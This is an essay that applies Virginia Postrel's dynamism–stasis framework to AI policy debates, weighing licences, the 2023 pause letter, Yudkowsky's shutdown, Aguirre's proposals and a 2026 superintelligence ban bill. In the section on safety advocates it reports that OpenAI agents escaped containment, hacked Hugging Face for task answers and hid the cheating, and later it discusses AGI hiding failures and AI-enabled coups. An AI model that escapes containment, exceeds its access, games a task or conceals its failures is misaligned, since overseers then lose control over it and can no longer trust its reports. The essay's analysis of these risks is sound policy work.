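# AI safety, AI ethics and accelerationism as dynamist or stasist positions

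## Postrel's categories and a test for applying them to AI

In 1998, the American journalist Virginia Postrel named two opposed outlooks on the future dynamism and stasis. Dynamists welcome change that nobody plans, because they think people learn by trying things and dropping what fails. Stasists want the future to be controlled or to resemble the past. Postrel believed this division was replacing left and right in American politics, and she applied it to trade, immigration, biotechnology and the early internet. Writers have since applied it to artificial intelligence.

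Three camps have done much of the arguing about AI policy since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The AI safety camp worries mainly that advanced systems will cause a catastrophe, either because people lose control of them or because someone uses them to do enormous damage. Its gravest concern is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The AI ethics camp concentrates on harm that AI already does, such as discrimination, the exploitation of workers and the growing power of AI companies. Accelerationists want developers to build AI as fast as possible with little or no restriction. Their best-known movement, effective accelerationism or e/acc, began online in 2022. Many people belong to none of these camps, and religious and traditionalist critics have their own objections.

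The usual pairs of labels fit this argument badly. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Helen Toner (2025), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, noted that critics portray safety advocates as anti-technology and risk-averse. But the advocates she knows are early adopters who admire the Industrial Revolution, and many of them like long-shot bets with a huge payoff. She thought Postrel's division came closer to what the critics dislike.

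### Dynamists, reactionaries and technocrats

Postrel opens the first chapter of *The Future and Its Enemies* with the first 1995 episode of Crossfire, a CNN programme that set a guest from the left against a guest from the right. The producers put Jeremy Rifkin, an antitechnology activist, on the left and expected the conservative host Pat Buchanan to attack him. Instead, the two men agreed. Both thought the high-tech economy was destroying jobs, doubted that ordinary workers could adapt, and wanted government to bring back the old conditions. Postrel argues that the Cold War had kept such people apart, and that once it ended, their shared attitude to the future mattered more.

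Postrel uses "dynamism" to mean evolution through variation, feedback and adaptation, which is narrower than change in general. Her opening example is Disneyland, which Walt Disney designed as a carefully controlled world but which kept changing. He intended the Autopia ride to teach children the rules of the road. They treated it as a demolition derby and wrecked thirty of the thirty-six cars, so the park rebuilt the ride to keep the cars in their lanes. Such failures are part of the dynamist process. In a 2022 interview, The UnPopulist's *Can Liberalism Make Peace Between the Future and Its Enemies?*, Postrel complained that many reviewers had taken her to mean that all change is good. She said that plenty of experiments turn out to be bad ideas, which is why she gives so much weight to criticism and competition.

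Reactionaries are one of two kinds of stasist. They prize stability and want to reverse change or hold an earlier way of life in place. Postrel finds them on both the right and the left. Buchanan longed for the world in which his father lived in one place and did one job all his life. Kirkpatrick Sale, an environmentalist and self-styled neo-Luddite, ended his speeches by smashing computers with a sledgehammer and proposed self-sufficient towns of five to ten thousand people. Rifkin was more moderate and would have let cities grow to 100,000 people.

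Technocrats prize control, and they favour the future as long as someone is in charge of making it go to plan. Postrel criticises Bill Clinton and Al Gore's 1996 slogan, a "bridge to the twenty-first century", because a bridge needs experts and blueprints, runs from one known point to another, and can't be moved afterwards. Her model case is Clinton's failed health plan, which would have set up a National Health Board, controlled prices, and fixed details down to the ratio of specialists to family doctors. She calls Ross Perot, the businessman who ran for president in 1992 and 1996, the purest technocrat in recent American politics. Republicans can be technocrats too. Newt Gingrich wrote in 1984 that the computer boom lacked a "coherent picture", and he praised Minitel, the French state telephone company's terminal network.

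*Progress and Its Enemies*, a 2024 restatement of Postrel's scheme in the economics newsletter Knowledge Problem, points out that stasis can include plenty of growth, provided that the growth is predictable and managed. Postrel's later examples of technocracy involved big, energetic projects. In *Rethinking our vision for the future, with Virginia Postrel*, a 2024 conversation with Brink Lindsey, she named Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who ran much of the Vietnam War, and the urban renewal schemes in which American cities seized and bulldozed whole neighbourhoods.

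### How the scheme changed, and what reviewers made of it

Postrel's first version of the idea, published in the Washington Post in April 1990, had only two groups, dynamists and stasists. She added the technocrats later. She told Geoff Kabaservice (2025), in *The libertarian prophet of the abundance movement, with Virginia Postrel*, that the difference between the two versions still matters, and used the abundance movement as an example. Its members, who want America to build far more housing, energy and infrastructure, count as dynamists under the 1990 scheme, but she puts Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, who wrote the movement's best-known book, nearer the technocrats under the 1998 scheme. Klein has read *The Future and Its Enemies* and told her that he is a technocrat.

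This matters for AI because someone who looks forward to advanced AI but wants experts to supervise its arrival would have counted as a dynamist in 1990 but as a stasist in 1998, when the third category appeared. Klein's answer also shows that a person can accept "technocrat" as a fair description. Postrel means it as criticism, but she thinks technocrats can be persuaded. She told Kabaservice that they are a very large group, and that whether dynamism prevails depends largely on whom they side with. By her account, centre-left technocrats sided with dynamists over the internet in the late 1990s, so few attempts to restrict it succeeded.

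Daniel Casse, writing in *Commentary* in 1999, called Postrel's scheme an attempt to repackage libertarianism. The political scientist James Ceaser disagreed in "Forward to the Future", a review for *The Weekly Standard* now hosted by the *Washington Examiner*. He argued that a libertarian values individual liberty as an end in itself, whereas for Postrel it seems to be mainly a means, justified by the progress it produces. He also worried that free societies have needed architects who thought about the whole political order, and that a theory of spontaneous growth has trouble accounting for them. In a 2022 interview with *The Dispatch*, Postrel said she regretted not separating dynamism from libertarianism more plainly, and noted that the book takes no position on redistribution or intellectual property. She told Kabaservice that dynamism is a form of liberalism that puts learning at the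 centre, where other liberals put justice or freedom.

The reply is good enough for present purposes, though the suspicion was reasonable, since nearly everyone Postrel criticises in her first chapter is a regulator or wants one. Her definition still leaves room for government. She suggested to Kabaservice that a carbon tax might be a sound policy because it creates a price and lets people decide how to respond. If dynamism simply meant "less government", every AI law would be stasist by definition and there would be nothing to test.

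Kirkus Reviews (1998) raised a different difficulty, asking whether a complex world divides so neatly and whether Postrel leaves room for any thoughtful critique of the future. In *Ask a Silly Question* (The Mises Review, 1999), David Gordon called the choice between stability and change an "absolutely perverse" question. The Kirkus complaint has some force. Postrel writes in her introduction that essentially all current social criticism is stasist, which is hard to reconcile with her insistence that dynamic systems depend on critics. Anyone who applied that remark as a rule would classify the AI ethics camp, which consists largely of social critics, as stasist without examining its proposals.

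### What dynamist rules look like

Dynamists want rules, and the interesting question is which ones. Postrel gave her answer in an essay that she adapted from the book, Reason's *The Bonds of Life*. Dynamist rules have five characteristics, here with one of her examples for each:

1. They let people, singly or in groups, act on what they themselves know. When the hairdresser Vidal Sassoon moved to New York in 1966, the state required him to pass a test in finger waving and pincurls, the very style of hairdressing he had spent his career getting rid of. He and his customers knew things about hair that the regulators did not.
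2. They apply to simple, generic units that people can combine in many ways. The internet's basic protocols move packets of data without regard to what is inside them, and so later users could build things the designers had never imagined.
3. They allow commitments that are credible, clear, lasting and enforceable. In Peru in the 1980s, the economist Hernando de Soto found that many people held land without secure title and had no way to enforce a long-term deal. He imagined owning a button-making machine and having a friend with the contacts to sell the buttons. Since neither could hold the other to their agreement, the friend would go into business with a relative instead, who made worse buttons.
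4. They protect criticism, competition and feedback, and they give nobody the privilege of experimenting while sheltered from failure. In 1970 Toyota learned that Volkswagen could change the dies on a large press in two hours, half Toyota's time. Toyota eventually got the job down to three minutes, and American carmakers then had to rethink their own factories.
5. They provide a general framework inside which people can set up narrower, competing sets of rules. Turkish law allowed local fishing cooperatives to make their own arrangements, and the fishers of Alanya spent more than a decade working out a rota that kept the peace and preserved the fish.

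The last item means that a strict rule is not necessarily stasist. Postrel says in the Reason essay that McDonald's may insist on the same menu everywhere, as long as customers can eat somewhere else. By the same reasoning, an AI company that refuses to release a model has made a choice within a competitive system. A law that requires every company to refuse is a different kind of rule, even if the wording is identical.

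### Four questions for AI proposals

The five characteristics describe whole systems, so individual AI proposals, such as a licence, a lawsuit or a subsidy, need a shorter test. The four questions below are this reference's reading of the book. Postrel never set them out as a test, and she might well weigh them differently.

| Question | Dynamist answer | Stasist answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the goal a named outcome or an open process? | An open process | A named outcome |
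| Does one authority decide, or many actors? | Many actors | One authority |
| Must new things get permission first, or answer for harm afterwards? | Answer for harm afterwards | Get permission first |
| Can rivals and critics correct mistakes? | Yes | No, or only if the authority agrees |

**Outcome or process.** In Postrel's account, every stasist programme has a central organising principle, and stasists disagree about what it should be. Gore wanted to organise civilisation around rescuing the environment, while Buchanan and Perot wanted to bring back the old industrial workforce. Dynamists can work together without agreeing on an outcome. But ruling out a single outcome is different from prescribing one. A law against fraud, for example, leaves the future about as open as before. A proposal that aims only to prevent human extinction might do the same, depending largely on how much of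 ordinary life somebody has to control to prevent it.

**One authority or many actors.** The Clinton health board is a clear case of a single authority. Public participation does not automatically make a process dynamist. The Port Huron Statement, written by student radicals in 1962, called for "public groupings" to make the basic social decisions. Postrel treats this as another form of technocracy, because people with time to sit through meetings gain a veto over everyone else's experiments. She is more favorable to elections. Speaking to Kabaservice, she grouped them with markets as emergent processes and reserved her scorn for activist groups that delay construction with hearings and lawsuits. An AI rule chosen by voters therefore fits her view somewhat better than one a standing board makes case by case.

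**Permission or answering for harm.** The web page for Postrel's *The Future & Its Enemies* (1998) defines stasis as a uniform society that changes "only with permission from some central authority". Her fullest example is the American Food and Drug Administration's 1992 moratorium on most silicone-gel breast implants. The agency's commissioner, David Kessler, explained that the law required a positive demonstration that the implants were safe, so regulators did not have to show that they were dangerous. Postrel thought there was no scientific evidence of serious harm, and that the burden of proof had decided the matter. The book gives weaker support to the other half of the test, answering for harm. Postrel says that people should bear the consequences of what they try, but she also blames the lawsuits that followed the moratorium for driving implants off the American market, so on her account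 liability can stop things too.

**Correction.** The Reason essay draws on the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, who valued capitalism because it leaves investment decisions to many people who lose money when they are wrong and cannot stop others from proving them wrong. A state monopoly fails this standard, and so does a private company that its rivals can no longer challenge, even if no official ever directed it.

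Correction is also the part of Postrel's scheme that is hardest to apply to AI. In her introduction, she asks whether people regard mistakes as permanent disasters or as correctable by-products of experiment, and she treats the answer as a sign of a person's outlook. That seems right for a hairstyle or a theme-park ride. But nobody can correct a mistake that kills everyone, and whether AI could lead to such a mistake is at least partly a question of fact, so two people who value trial and error equally may answer it differently.

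A proposal can get dynamist answers to some of the four questions and stasist answers to others. For example, the grain trade of the nineteenth-century Midwest grew quickly after the Chicago Board of Trade sorted grain into a few broad grades. A single body set the grades, which is a stasist answer to the question about authority. But the grades were generic, farmers and merchants used them for whatever deals they liked, and Postrel offers them as an example of a good rule. One stasist answer is therefore a reason to look harder at a proposal, while four make a fairly clear case that it is stasist.

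If a proposal is stasist, the complaint behind it shows which kind. Technocrats object that change lacks control, while reactionaries object that it destroys something worth keeping. Global trade had critics of both kinds in the 1990s. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. objected that computerised markets were weakening the power of nations to tax and regulate, and Buchanan objected that trade was breaking up settled communities. Although both might have voted for the same tariff, Postrel classes Schlesinger as a technocrat and Buchanan as a reactionary.

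A policy often does not show whether its supporters are reactionaries or technocrats, because reactionaries have to rely on technocratic agencies and methods. Postrel argues that in the implant moratorium, an expert agency acted on a distaste for artificial bodies but justified its decision in terms of risk and benefit. Finding out which objection lies behind a rule requires reading its supporters' arguments, which may be both reactionary and technocratic. In Postrel's view, Gore combined technocratic policy with rhetoric that was often reactionary.

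Someone who objects to losing something to new technology isn't necessarily a reactionary. The original Luddites, whose name is now used for opponents of technology, smashed power looms in early nineteenth-century England. Postrel told The UnPopulist that they weren't stasists. They were hand weavers who had prospered because an earlier machine gave them plentiful thread, and the looms threatened their living at a time when unemployment could mean their children starved. She still thinks the looms had to go ahead, but she describes the weavers as defending their own interests rather than a theory of the good society. The same may be true of a translator or an illustrator who objects to AI today.

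### Why proposals come before people: Elon Musk

In May 2022 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat used Postrel's scheme to explain Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Douthat wrote that Musk was a dynamist, somebody committed above all to exploration and discovery, and that neither "conservative" nor "libertarian" quite fitted him. In *Defending Dynamism and Getting Stuff Done*, Postrel called this a good analysis but quibbled that dynamism also gives an important role to criticism and competition, since not every new idea is a good one.

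Her quibble matters more than she made it sound. Douthat added that a dynamist might, at the extreme, prefer a monarchy that protects innovation to a democracy that discourages it. A monarch who backs rocket development would satisfy his definition but do badly on two of the four questions, because one person decides and nobody can correct him.

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause their most powerful training runs for at least six months. That same year he founded xAI, which makes the Grok models and competes with those laboratories. He may have changed his mind, wanted his rivals to wait while he caught up, or sincerely thought AI was dangerous and that he had better be the one to build it. The evidence for his motives is thin, but the classification doesn't depend on them. Asking everyone to stop the same activity at the same time leans towards stasis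 on the question of who decides. Entering the market with a rival product is strongly dynamist, an example of what Postrel calls criticism by example.

Postrel would probably not be surprised. She told The UnPopulist that her categories are "the map, not the landscape", and that most people have elements of all of them. The same person may want builders to put up houses freely and want the Food and Drug Administration to regulate very tightly. Anyone who gives Musk a single label has to explain away either the letter or the company. Treating the letter and the company as separate proposals gives each its own answer, and a verdict on Musk, or on a whole camp, can wait until there are enough answers to show a pattern.

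## Are AI safety advocates technocrats? Licences, pauses and bans

Many AI safety advocates are happy to rely on trial and error for ordinary technology. They argue for central control of AI because they think that AI more capable than its makers could be an exception.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that nobody could control AI far more capable than people. Engineers train a neural network until it scores well at its tasks rather than writing out what it will do, and nobody can then work out its reasons from the enormous set of numbers inside it. So its makers can't reliably predict its behaviour, which matters less while the system is weak and a person can switch it off. But once AI systems match human AI researchers, Aguirre expects them to speed up the building of their own successors until their abilities far outstrip ours. The result would be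 a system with goals of its own that people could neither understand nor predict. It might treat people well, but if it didn't, they would have no chance to try again.

In "Engineering the future", a later chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre also argues that people who wait can still have the benefits of superhuman AI once somebody knows how to build it safely, whereas people who rush may lose everything. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive and calls this a real drawback. He claims that "almost everyone" would still share in the rewards, but those who die of these diseases in the meantime would not.

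The argument succeeds only if the worst failure is final and smaller failures beforehand teach people too little to avoid it. The second condition is easier to dispute. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face, looking for answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide the cheating. A dynamist can treat this as useful feedback, since people found out and can now fix their procedures. A safety advocate would reply that the developers failed to contain the agents, and that more capable ones might have succeeded in hiding the evidence. More incidents like it probably won't settle the matter, because people would see a run of recoverable failures whichever side is right.

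### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general form of the argument in a 2019 paper, "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A white ball is a technology that greatly improves human welfare. A black ball, in the definition that *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes, "by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Nobody can put a ball back. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they move far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This is a world like today's, where states can't reliably prevent crimes, no effective global government exists, and many actors have very different motives.

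His first type of vulnerability, "easy nukes", shows why those conditions matter. If anybody could build a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials, a few murderous people could destroy cities, and punishing them afterwards would achieve little. Bostrom concludes that a general ability to handle inventions of this type would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", which in some scenarios would have to be in place before the invention was made.

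Helen Toner calls Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* probably her least favourite paper on existential risk, and finds it hard to imagine anything more stasist than its conclusion about surveillance. A single system would watch everyone and intervene before they acted, and the people being watched would have trouble correcting those running it. But the conclusion is narrower than it sounds. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* pointed out that Bostrom was discussing a biological "black ball", a technology so powerful that one malicious use could start a pandemic and kill billions. Bostrom also wrote that the reason for surveillance and global governance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and he discussed the dangers of both. Toner says it isn't clear whether he meant the paper as a recommendation or as an exploration of possibilities.

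When people ask Toner what she would do about black balls instead, she answers that if they exist, humanity is probably doomed anyway. She also complains that safety thinkers fixate on remedies for black balls without asking how much damage those remedies do if the urn holds none. She adds that many inventions may be grey, meaning that their danger depends on how society handles them. Her first answer is the weakest, because Bostrom's point is that sufficient policing might save a civilisation that would otherwise be doomed. The other two are much better because they take into account the harm a remedy does if it proves unnecessary.

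Advanced AI is also harder to make than an easy nuke, which favours the safety camp. Training a leading model takes a great deal of specialised hardware, which only a few companies make, and Aguirre argues that governments could enforce limits through that supply chain. If so, they would need to monitor chip factories and data centres, but not private homes. This advantage may not last, because better training methods let developers get the same abilities from fewer chips.

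### Toner's diagnosis

Toner read Postrel's book on the recommendation of Adam Thierer, a libertarian technology policy analyst who often criticises the safety camp. In May 2025 she concluded that AI safety isn't inherently stasist, but that some of the policies its advocates favour are, and that the community "can have a stasist vibe". She gives five pieces of evidence, starting with Bostrom's paper.

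**Few projects.** Safety advocates long assumed that the world would be better off with fewer leading AI projects, and perhaps ideally only one. Governments could more easily oversee a small group, and its members could more easily agree to slow down if they came close to human-level AI without knowing how to make it safe. Toner cites a 2013 paper, "Racing to the Precipice", which found that having fewer competing teams helps, as does less enmity between them.

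**Nonproliferation.** Some advocates try to prevent misuse by limiting how many people can get dangerous technology. Aguirre compares powerful models to nuclear and explosive technology and wants strong restrictions on their public release, because anyone with a copy can usually remove a model's safeguards. Toner criticises nonproliferation in general, though she too would make it somewhat harder to openly release the most advanced models.

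For some months in 2023, the standard recommendation among people who worked on existential risk was to require a licence to train the most advanced models.

People in some AI safety circles ask each other what their "theory of victory" is, meaning the end state they are working towards. Toner thinks it is a mistake to fix on one outcome. The vast majority of the theories she has heard involve a single project building human-level AI, and their proponents usually leave what happens next for somebody to work out later.

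The preference for a single project is the most damaging item, and it also undermines the camp's own argument. If the danger is an uncorrectable mistake, a project with no rivals has nobody in a position to show that it is making one. Its defenders can answer that rivals in a race might all skip the same precautions, so competition would produce haste and very little correction. That may well be right about the final months of a race, but it is much less relevant to who should hold the power afterwards.

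Toner's evidence comes mostly from her own experience of the community, and outsiders can't easily check a "vibe". But she knows the camp from inside, and she also reports counter-evidence. She says interest in concentration of power as a danger in its own right is growing, and credits Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, with promoting it. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher outside the camp, takes the potential power of advanced AI seriously but argues that centralised power is a worse danger than misaligned superintelligence.

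Toner also asks critics to accept that AI threatens dynamism itself. A world in which machines made the decisions and people were dead or powerless wouldn't count as dynamist, however inventive its economy. Toner acknowledges that Postrel doesn't write directly about this, but it is a fair extension of a theory about how people learn. It means that a dynamist could support some central control to keep people able to experiment and learn. How much control a dynamist could support depends on the policy, and AI safety advocates have proposed several very different ones.

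### Licences

The licensing idea came from "Frontier AI Regulation", a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues on frontier models, meaning highly capable general models that might endanger public safety. Before releasing a model, developers would assess its risks and let outsiders examine it. They would use the findings to decide whether to release it, and would monitor it afterwards. They would also register with the government and report to it. Anderljung and colleagues considered several ways to make companies comply, starting with industry self-regulation. A government could go further by giving a supervisory authority the power to enforce the standards or by requiring a licence.

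Registration leaves the decision to build with the company, so it does fairly well on the four questions. Licensing requires the company to get a regulator's permission first, which makes it the most straightforwardly technocratic of these proposals. It still leaves the goal open, because companies may build anything the regulator approves, but newcomers can challenge established companies only if the regulator lets them in.

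Officials testing AI might check for last year's dangers and miss this year's, like the examiners who wanted pincurls from Vidal Sassoon. But a dangerous model could harm people who never agreed to the risk, whereas a customer who dislikes a haircut at least chose the hairdresser. Toner helped organise two workshops on licensing in August 2023 and came away convinced that it wasn't feasible, at least then.

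### The pause letter and Yudkowsky's shutdown

The open letter that Musk signed in March 2023 came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Aguirre co-founded. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. If the laboratories wouldn't agree to it quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. Work on less powerful systems could continue.

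Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superhuman AI for two decades, declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an essay for *Time*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the large computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and cap the computing power used for training, lowering the cap as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data centre, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike.

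Thierer attacked both proposals in April 2023 on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes government control of technology. He called Yudkowsky's position "quite insane" and the wider mood the fastest-growing technopanic of his 31-year career. He also described Yudkowsky as open to the use of nuclear weapons, which isn't quite accurate. Yudkowsky wrote that states should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to stop a large training run, but he didn't propose a nuclear attack.

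Thierer and two co-authors argued that existing law already governs AI. They said that courts, civil rights law, consumer protection and the power to recall defective products could handle most of its problems, and that legislators could add new tools in response to actual problems rather than anticipated ones. Thierer also quoted Bloomberg's editors, who doubted that a six-month pause would do much to halt AI but feared that it would grow into a more general opposition to progress. The letter's signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only once people were confident that the effects would be positive, and the editors objected that nobody can ever be fully confident of that about a technology.

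The objection about proof is strong. The letter puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, as David Kessler did with breast implants. Thierer's remedy is a textbook dynamist answer to the question about permission. But it assumes that there will always be a court in which to sue afterwards, which the safety camp denies, and calling the fear a technopanic doesn't show that it is wrong.

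Later events only partly support the editors' prediction. The laboratories never paused, and some later bills were much more sweeping than the letter. The forum post *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data...* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez cited the letter in one such bill, which sought to stop the building of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. The demands grew, but AI systems also became far more capable, and a person might ask for stricter rules for that reason without turning against progress.

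Thierer was also preparing a paper on existential risk and global governance, part of a trilogy in favour of decentralised, flexible rules over top-down bans. This kind of criticism is strongest against global enforcement. Postrel tolerates strict companies because customers can go elsewhere, which nobody could do under a worldwide ban. If the enforcing states set the limit too low, there would be no country outside the system to show what everyone else was missing.

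### Aguirre's gates

Aguirre is more selective than Yudkowsky about what to prohibit. He wants to close the "gates" to systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and to permit nearly everything else, which he calls Tool AI. He would accept AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, because it only plays Go. A general system that waits for questions can also be acceptable.

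His proposal has four parts:

1. Companies would measure and report the computation they use to train and run AI, with technical methods to verify the figures.
2. Governments would set hard caps on that computation, through law and through security features built into the chips.
3. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, meaning that they would pay for harm whether or not they had been careless. Makers of more limited systems would get some protection from it.
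4. The most dangerous systems would need extensive guarantees of safety before anyone developed or deployed them, with lighter rules for weaker or more specialised ones.

Strict liability is a dynamist rule because it makes people answer for harm afterwards. A computing cap is stasist on the question of permission, but it has one dynamist merit. The same limit applies to everyone, so no board has to judge the worth of each new idea. The guarantees in the fourth part would again require a board to make such judgments.

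Besides closing the gates, Aguirre suggests public or nonprofit development of AI, a state fund holding shares in AI companies, payments to the people whose data trains the models, and a cultural shift towards valuing human labour that is hard to automate. He writes that ways of spreading power more widely won't emerge by default and "must be deliberately engineered and governed". Postrel could have used that phrase to illustrate technocracy. A dynamist who feared superintelligence would probably support closing the gates but reject most of the rest of this programme.

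### The Sanders–Casar bill

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit superintelligence in the United States. Alina Maria Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines a system as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An early outline by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold, which included systems that match people across a broad range of tasks or that somebody could easily modify to do so.

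The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. That is close to outside estimates for GPT-4, so the threshold is roughly the same as the one in the 2023 letter. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. The bill therefore revives, in a much harsher form, the licensing idea that Toner described as short-lived.

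The bill's most far-reaching provision covers systems with "precursor" traits. As Del Schlangen explains in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to get round restrictions and hack into computers, to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions. Because the sponsors said that today's models can automate research and hack into computers, Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. The wording seems to support this conclusion.

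Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. He has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. That would leave more room for other AI development if its drafters defined the term. According to Schlangen, the present bill mentions the term once and doesn't define it.

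AI safety advocates don't all support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a software engineer at Google DeepMind who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but said a more measured approach was necessary.

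The table gives each proposal's answers to the four questions.

| Proposal | Outcome or process | Who decides | Permission or answering for harm | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licence for frontier models (2023) | Open process | A regulator | Permission first | Licensed rivals can compete; others can't |
| Pause letter (2023) | Open process after a delay | Laboratories together, or governments if they refuse | No training above GPT-4's level during the pause | Yes, once the pause ends |
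| Yudkowsky's shutdown (2023) | Rules out one outcome | Allied governments, by force if necessary | No permission available | Only if the governments relent |
| Aguirre's gates (2025) | Rules out one outcome, with a plan for much of the rest | Governments, later by international agreement | Caps and guarantees first, plus strict liability | Yes for Tool AI, hardly beyond the gates |
| Sanders–Casar bill (2026) | Rules out one outcome | A federal department | Charter and approval first | Congress would have to lift the ban |

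### Is a ban technocratic?

Postrel's technocrats have a plan for how things should turn out, but a ban on superintelligence doesn't include one. In principle, a legislature could pass the ban as a single sentence and leave enforcement to prosecutors and courts, as it does with fraud. Such a law would be clear and lasting, and nobody would have to justify a new idea to a commission. On those points, a plain ban is closer to Postrel's dynamist rules than a licence is, even though it forbids more.

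The comparison with fraud fails for two reasons. First, a machine that outperforms people at most tasks might have countless uses, so banning it would rule out many possible futures to prevent one outcome. Second, fraud has victims who can complain, whereas a prosecutor who waited for a superintelligence to do harm might be too late. Enforcement must therefore begin with precursors, and somebody has to judge what "could lead to" the forbidden thing. Under the sponsors' outline, their agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. The ban needs no plan in theory, but in practice it would need expert supervisors. A limit on computation would leave them less discretion than a list of traits, though it would also catch harmless systems and miss dangerous ones that use little computation.

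The reasons advocates give also suggest technocracy more than reaction. Sanders argued that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them continue. Aguirre wants governments to "take control of the AI development process". Postrel heard the same complaint in the 1990s from critics of global trade, who worried that nobody was in control, and she asked whom they wanted to put in control. Her question is a strong challenge to Aguirre's wider programme and to a permanent department. It is a weaker answer to the underlying fear, because nobody ever controlled the world economy, whereas the safety camp worries that something other than a person will be in control.

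By Postrel's definition, someone who supports charters for advanced AI is a technocrat about advanced AI. They may still be a dynamist about housing, medicine and most software, as many AI safety advocates seem to be. Someone who wants only a narrow prohibition fits the technocratic category poorly. Forbidding a whole line of development is stasist, but a person can want that without wanting experts to direct the rest.

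A fixed end date makes a restriction easier to correct, because it lapses unless somebody renews it, and anyone who thought it foolish can then try to show they were right. It doesn't change who decides or whether people need permission in the meantime. The defence that a restriction is temporary applies best to the 2023 letter, though even its signatories asked for "at least" six months.

Later proposals replace the date with a condition. The data-centre bill would stay in force until Congress acted. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would last until a department had enough staff and rules, so a Congress that refused to fund the department could prolong the pause indefinitely. Aguirre would allow such systems once humanity has the scientific understanding and the institutions to build them safely, and the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, a short public appeal, called for a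 prohibition until there was scientific consensus and public support. These conditions at least concern the danger itself, but they resemble the positive demonstration of safety that Kessler demanded for implants. Such a demonstration may be harder for a superintelligence, because researchers may not be able to show that one is safe without building something close to it.

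## Safety proposals that rely on disclosure, audits and defensive technology

Licences and bans let a government agency make decisions about AI. Some safety advocates fear such concentrated power nearly as much as they fear runaway AI, and they don't trust a leading AI company with it either. They want outsiders to see what developers are doing and society to be harder to damage if something goes wrong.

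The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* starts from a prediction that the first company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) will keep it secret for months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, makes this argument and defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He estimates that companies already wait three to nine months before announcing a new capability, and he thinks publicity about AGI could provoke a public backlash, spur rivals to move faster or lead to a forced shutdown. The Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding.

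A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks a hurried team would probably produce both failures that the AI tries to hide and failures that it doesn't, and that a single hidden failure could be catastrophic once the system was more capable than its makers. If the AI turned out to be obedient, the same small group would have unprecedented power, which even well-meaning leaders might abuse. For example, they might ask their AI how to avoid standing trial for risks they had taken earlier.

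Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes an extreme case in which millions of superintelligent systems help one person seize power. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if up to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, about ten minds would decide almost everything. Such an economy would contain very little independent judgment, even if it looked busy and competitive from outside.

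Kokotajlo no longer thinks that openness would make matters worse by intensifying the race to build AGI. He thinks that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that China would find out by spying anyway, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb. He also used to assume that the best protection was for good people to build AGI first, and that openness was all or nothing. But the public could know what the newest systems can do without anyone getting the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy).

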